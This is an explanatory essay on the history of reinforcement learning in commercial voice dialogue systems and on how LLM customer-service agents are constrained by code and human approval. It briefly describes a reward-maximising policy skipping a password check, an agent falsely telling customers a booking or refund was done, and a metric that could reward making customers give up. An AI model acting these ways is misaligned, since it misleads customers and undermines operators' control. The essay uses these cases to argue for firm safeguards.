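Liisa Vaht's seminar slides on the paper outline a typical project. The developer collects the client's requirements, writes a specification, draws the call flow, builds the grammars that list what the recogniser can accept, and connects the client's databases. Testers then check that the system follows the specification exactly. This reflects the rule of VUI-completeness (VUI stands for voice user interface), formulated in Pieraccini and Huerta's *Where Do We Go from Here?* (2005): "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour." The only acceptable outcomes of a call are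 that the caller completes the task or that the system switches to a planned fallback, such as a transfer to an operator.

The rule requires behaviour that people can foresee, whether or not it is good. A flowchart-based system that mishears "Italian" and offers an Indian restaurant satisfies the rule, because a designer specified that branch. A learned policy that recovers from the error might violate it, if nobody could have predicted what the policy would do.

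Testers can check 1,000 situations one by one, but they can't check every input to a policy that takes a set of probabilities, because there are infinitely many. This is less of a problem for a small learned policy. NJFun's had 42 choices, which a designer could have checked on one printed page.

### Fixing one action

In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems: Comparing Strengths and Weaknesses for Practical Deployment*, Paek (2006) asked whether the method was ready for commercial use. In his main example, a client complains that the system did something puzzling after several exchanges, and the developer has to fix that one action. The developer could fix a flowchart by editing a condition, but in a learned system may have to change the reward, the state, the transition probabilities or the discount factor, and any of these changes can affect other actions too.

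Suppose a client complains that the restaurant system confirms the type of food too often, and the developer raises the turn penalty to make it confirm less. The penalty applies to the whole dialogue, so the system also confirms the area and price range less often, which the client had not asked for.

Adding information causes similar trouble. If a developer finds after launch that the system should consider something new, such as whether the caller has phoned before, they can add a branch to a flowchart, but with reinforcement learning they have to add a variable to the state and relearn the entire policy.

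Paek also doubted that developers could set the reward. He called it perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the method, because researchers almost always chose it by intuition, even though the system's behaviour is very sensitive to it. Most developers had little experience of optimisation, so Paek expected them to accept the default reward and later wonder why the system behaved as it did. The right reward can also depend on the caller. A short call suits someone buying a plane ticket, but someone comparing holiday prices may want a long one.

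Williams conceded in 2010 that practitioners tried different rewards until the resulting policy looked reasonable. A developer who can recognise a reasonable policy could often have written one directly, with less effort.

Paek pointed to speech recognition as a precedent. A recogniser can use a grammar, which lists the phrases it accepts, or a statistical language model, which estimates the probability of any sequence of words. Statistical models had been around longer, but commercial developers preferred grammars because they could predict exactly what changing a grammar would do.

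He also doubted the researchers' comparisons. They often compared learned and hand-written policies by average reward, although nobody had tuned the hand-written policies to earn that reward. He argued that a fair test would first tune the hand-written confidence thresholds for the same reward.

Paek thought reinforcement learning was "probably not" ready. He still thought it offered the best hope of automating dialogue management and that a learned policy could give a developer a useful first draft. But developers would hand over control only if learned policies always beat their own, in every domain.

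### Letting designers list the options

Researchers answered the objection about control by having people specify which actions the system could take and using reinforcement learning to choose among them. *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (Williams, 2008) describes a version built at AT&T, which Williams also presented that year as "The best of both worlds".

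An ordinary hand-written program keeps a dialogue state n and outputs one action. Williams changed it to output a set of allowed actions, G(n). A POMDP tracker runs alongside it, and a learned value function chooses from the set:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\in G(n)} \hat Q(\hat x, a)$$

Here x̂ is a short list of features, some from the belief state and some from the hand-written program. If the program allows only one action, the system takes it regardless of the learned values.

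Williams explains why a penalty in the reward can't replace a hard-coded business rule. The rule is a constraint, while the penalty is only a preference that other rewards can outweigh. Suppose a bank wants callers to give a password before they transfer money, and the designer subtracts 500 points whenever a fraudster succeeds. If one caller in 1,000 is a fraudster, skipping the password loses an average of 0.5 points per call but saves a turn, which is worth 1 point. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore skips the password. If the program blocks transfers until the caller gives the password, the policy can't skip it, whatever the reward.

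The test system was a voice dialler that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees. Its designer required it to open by asking for a name. The system could ask for a location only if several people shared the name, and could transfer the call only after trying to confirm the person. Williams compared this system with the old hand-written dialler and with a POMDP that could take any action at any time, training the two learned versions on 10 to 10,000 simulated dialogues.

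With enough training, both learned versions completed more calls than the hand-written dialler and performed about equally well. The version with the designer's rules reached that level with far fewer dialogues, and its results varied less between training runs. The rules therefore did not exclude the best policies in this task. However, Williams trained and tested on the same simulation, a practice Paek had compared to cheating. AT&T then installed one of the trained policies on its internal phone system, alongside the old dialler.

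This method is similar to NJFun's restricted choices and PyDial's action masks. It guarantees the client that the system won't take forbidden actions, but developers still have to build a POMDP and can't easily see why the system chooses one allowed action over another. Putois, Laroche and Bretier made both criticisms in *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (2010). They worked at Orange Labs, the research arm of France Telecom, and had put a different version into a commercial service.

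### A repair line in France

The 1013+ service handled faults on French landlines. It asked callers why they were phoning, tested the line, and if it found a fault, tried to book a technician's visit. If it couldn't agree a time with the caller, it transferred the call to an operator. From October 2009, the booking part learned from its calls with customers. Putois and colleagues call 1013+ the first commercial spoken dialogue system with online learning.

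Designers drew the call flow as usual, in a graphical tool, but could leave several alternatives at any point. In 1013+ there were three kinds:

- The system either proposed a time or asked the caller to suggest one.
- It referred to itself as "I", as "we", or not at all.
- It used different wordings or intonations for the same sentence.

Laroche, Putois and Bretier, in *Optimising a handcrafted dialogue system design*, give three reasons for learning at this level instead of choosing a dialogue act at every turn: developers need less expertise, each choice depends on only a few relevant variables, and people can read and reuse the results.

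The drawback is that these few variables do not record everything that matters for the rest of the call, so the Markov property no longer holds. The team therefore used an algorithm that does not depend on it. According to *Online adaptation of dialogue systems* (Jurčíček, Gašić and colleagues, 2011), a report on the European project that funded the work, the algorithm compares the estimated value of each past choice with that of the option that now has the highest estimate. If the system used a wording that now looks 2 points worse than the best one, the difference is −2. The algorithm learns mainly from choices whose difference is close to zero.

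The reward was +30 for an appointment, +10 for a transfer to an operator, 0 if the caller hung up, and −1 each time the system failed to hear or understand. Callers had to confirm the appointment anyway, so the system did not have to ask whether they were satisfied.

| How the call ended | Random choice among alternatives | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment booked | 51% | 70% |
| Transferred to an operator | about 36% | about 20% |
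| Neither | about 13% | about 10% |

Most of the gain came from calls that would otherwise have gone to an operator, so the benefit to the company was direct. Putois and colleagues report about 8,000 calls a month for booking. At that volume, the learned policy would book about 1,500 more appointments a month than random choice. (The same paper also mentions 8,000 appointments a week, which would make the effect much larger.)

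The 51% score came from a system choosing at random, not from the older hand-written service. Jurčíček and colleagues report that the learned version also did significantly better with real callers than a carefully tuned hand-written setup. France Telecom researchers co-wrote that report.

The system learned to propose times itself and to use the impersonal style. When it asked callers to suggest a time, they hesitated or discussed it with someone at home, and the recogniser made more mistakes. A designer can read a result like this, check that it makes sense and apply it elsewhere. The tool also showed, on the flowchart, how callers had responded to each alternative. For one wording, about 12% of callers gave no answer in time, and of the answers the system recognised, 80% accepted the proposed time.

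Exploring on customers still meant losing some appointments. Although designers considered every alternative acceptable, choosing among them at random booked 19 fewer appointments per 100 calls than the learned policy. On day 20, the company added new servers, which each had to learn from scratch, and the average score fell noticeably before it recovered. By the second month, the new servers had learned the same policy as the old ones. Copying the policy to them would presumably have avoided the dip, but Putois and colleagues wanted each server to adapt to its own part of the customer base.

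### Apple and Amazon

In October 2015, Apple bought VocalIQ, a company that grew out of Young's group at Cambridge. Apple did not say what it planned to do with the technology. The purchase shows that Apple valued the group's work or its people, but it is not evidence that Siri came to use a learned policy.

In 2019, Pragaash Ponnusamy and colleagues at Amazon described how Alexa learned from people who reworded a request that had failed. A program pooled these attempts from millions of customers, found wordings that usually worked, and substituted them for the ones that didn't. In live tests, this cut the error rate for those requests by more than 30%.

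In 2022, Mohammad Kachuee and colleagues, also at Amazon, described a contextual bandit that chose which of Alexa's applications should handle a request. A contextual bandit is a one-step form of reinforcement learning that chooses an action based on the current situation and receives a reward, without planning for later turns. To avoid sudden changes for customers, they limited how far each new version could depart from the one in use.

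| System | What learning chose | Where the options came from | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T voice dialler | Next question or transfer | Hand-written program | Correct transfer, in simulation |
| France Telecom's repair line | Wording, style, who proposes a time | Designers | Confirmed appointment |
| Alexa, rewording | Replacement for a failed request | Customers' own wordings | Whether the new wording worked |
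| Alexa, routing | Application to handle a request | Existing applications | Customers' reactions |

None of these systems learned a complete policy from customers. The dialler came closest, but it learned in simulation and served AT&T's own staff. The three that learned from the public made local choices among options that people had supplied in advance.

### Technology, cost or control

Local learning succeeded within weeks on a service of moderate size in France, which suggests that the algorithms were not the main obstacle. Technical limits better explain why products did not adopt complete learned policies. Hand-written policies still performed better in almost every PyDial task in 2017. Williams had hoped in 2010 to see commercial deployment in the near future, but in 2013 Young and colleagues, who had spent years on such systems, wrote that it was "probably still some way off".

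Measuring success was a more general obstacle. A booking line records a confirmed appointment, but a line that answers questions often records only that the caller hung up. Orange's *From research to industry*, an article from about 2016, raises the question of whether such a caller got the answer or gave up. This also limits local learning, because a system can't learn which greeting works better without data on which calls succeeded.

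The same article gives the best evidence that control mattered in its own right, in its account of Layla El Asri's doctoral work at Orange. She tried to remove the obstacles that Paek had listed. Her method learned the reward from users' ratings and summarised the state as fewer than 20 typical situations, so a designer could see what the system had learned to do in each one. She applied it to an appointment system, using 1,734 rated dialogues.

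According to the article, developers were still reluctant to use reinforcement learning because they valued robust, readable and maintainable code more than performance. They preferred a simple system even when researchers had shown that reinforcement learning could halve the number of failed dialogues. If developers turned down a gain of that size, better algorithms alone would not have changed their minds.

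This is one researcher's account of colleagues at one company. Their preference for hand-written flows may have been partly economic. Developers have to maintain a telephone service for years, and any of them can edit a flowchart, but few can retrain a policy. Reinforcement learning also took a lot of computation, and Orange had not yet worked out how to run it without risking interruptions to the service.

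The exceptions suggest that control over the service and a way to measure success mattered most. France Telecom and Amazon both ran the services they were improving, so they did not have to persuade an outside client to accept a system that would change after delivery. Both had enough traffic to learn from and some automatic sign of success. A firm that built a custom system for a client with a few hundred calls a day usually lacked these advantages.

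### Customer service with language models

Pretraining removed many of these obstacles. A company that uses a language model to answer customers doesn't have to define a state, choose a reward, simulate 100,000 dialogues before launch or let the agent try out actions on customers to learn which ones work. Customers can phrase a request in ways that no grammar lists. To make the agent take account of something new, a developer can add a sentence to its instructions in an afternoon.

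Nobody can test every path, because customers can write anything and the model can reply in countless ways. Fixing a single action has become difficult again. A new instruction may correct one reply and change others, and the developer can't tell which from the model's weights. Agents are also unreliable. The one in Zhou and colleagues' trials failed more than a third of its tasks with people.

Companies therefore still put fixed rules around the model. OpenAI's 2025 guide to building agents advises developers to use an ordinary program where fixed rules are enough. For agents, it recommends rating each tool's risk by whether the tool only reads data or changes it, whether the action can be undone, and how much money is involved. It also recommends that a person approve high-risk actions, such as cancelling orders or issuing large refunds, until the agent has proved reliable.

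This arrangement resembles Williams's dialler, in which ordinary code decides which actions are possible and a learned model chooses among them. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since anyone who has to guarantee a rule is likely to arrive at the same design. As in the bank example, an instruction to check a customer's identity works like a preference, because the model may fail to follow it, while code that blocks a refund until the check succeeds works like a constraint.

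A designer wrote the dialler's prompts, however, while a language model writes its own sentences. Code can stop an agent from issuing a refund, but it can't easily stop the agent from telling a customer that the refund is on its way, as Llama did with bookings in the 2024 experiments. A company that can't accept this risk has to go back to prepared text for such messages.

Success is also still difficult to measure, and the measure now affects prices. Intercom charges for each conversation that Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves. In 2025, it counted a conversation as resolved if the customer said the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. A customer who gives up may therefore count as a success, and a policy trained on this measure could improve its score by making people give up sooner.
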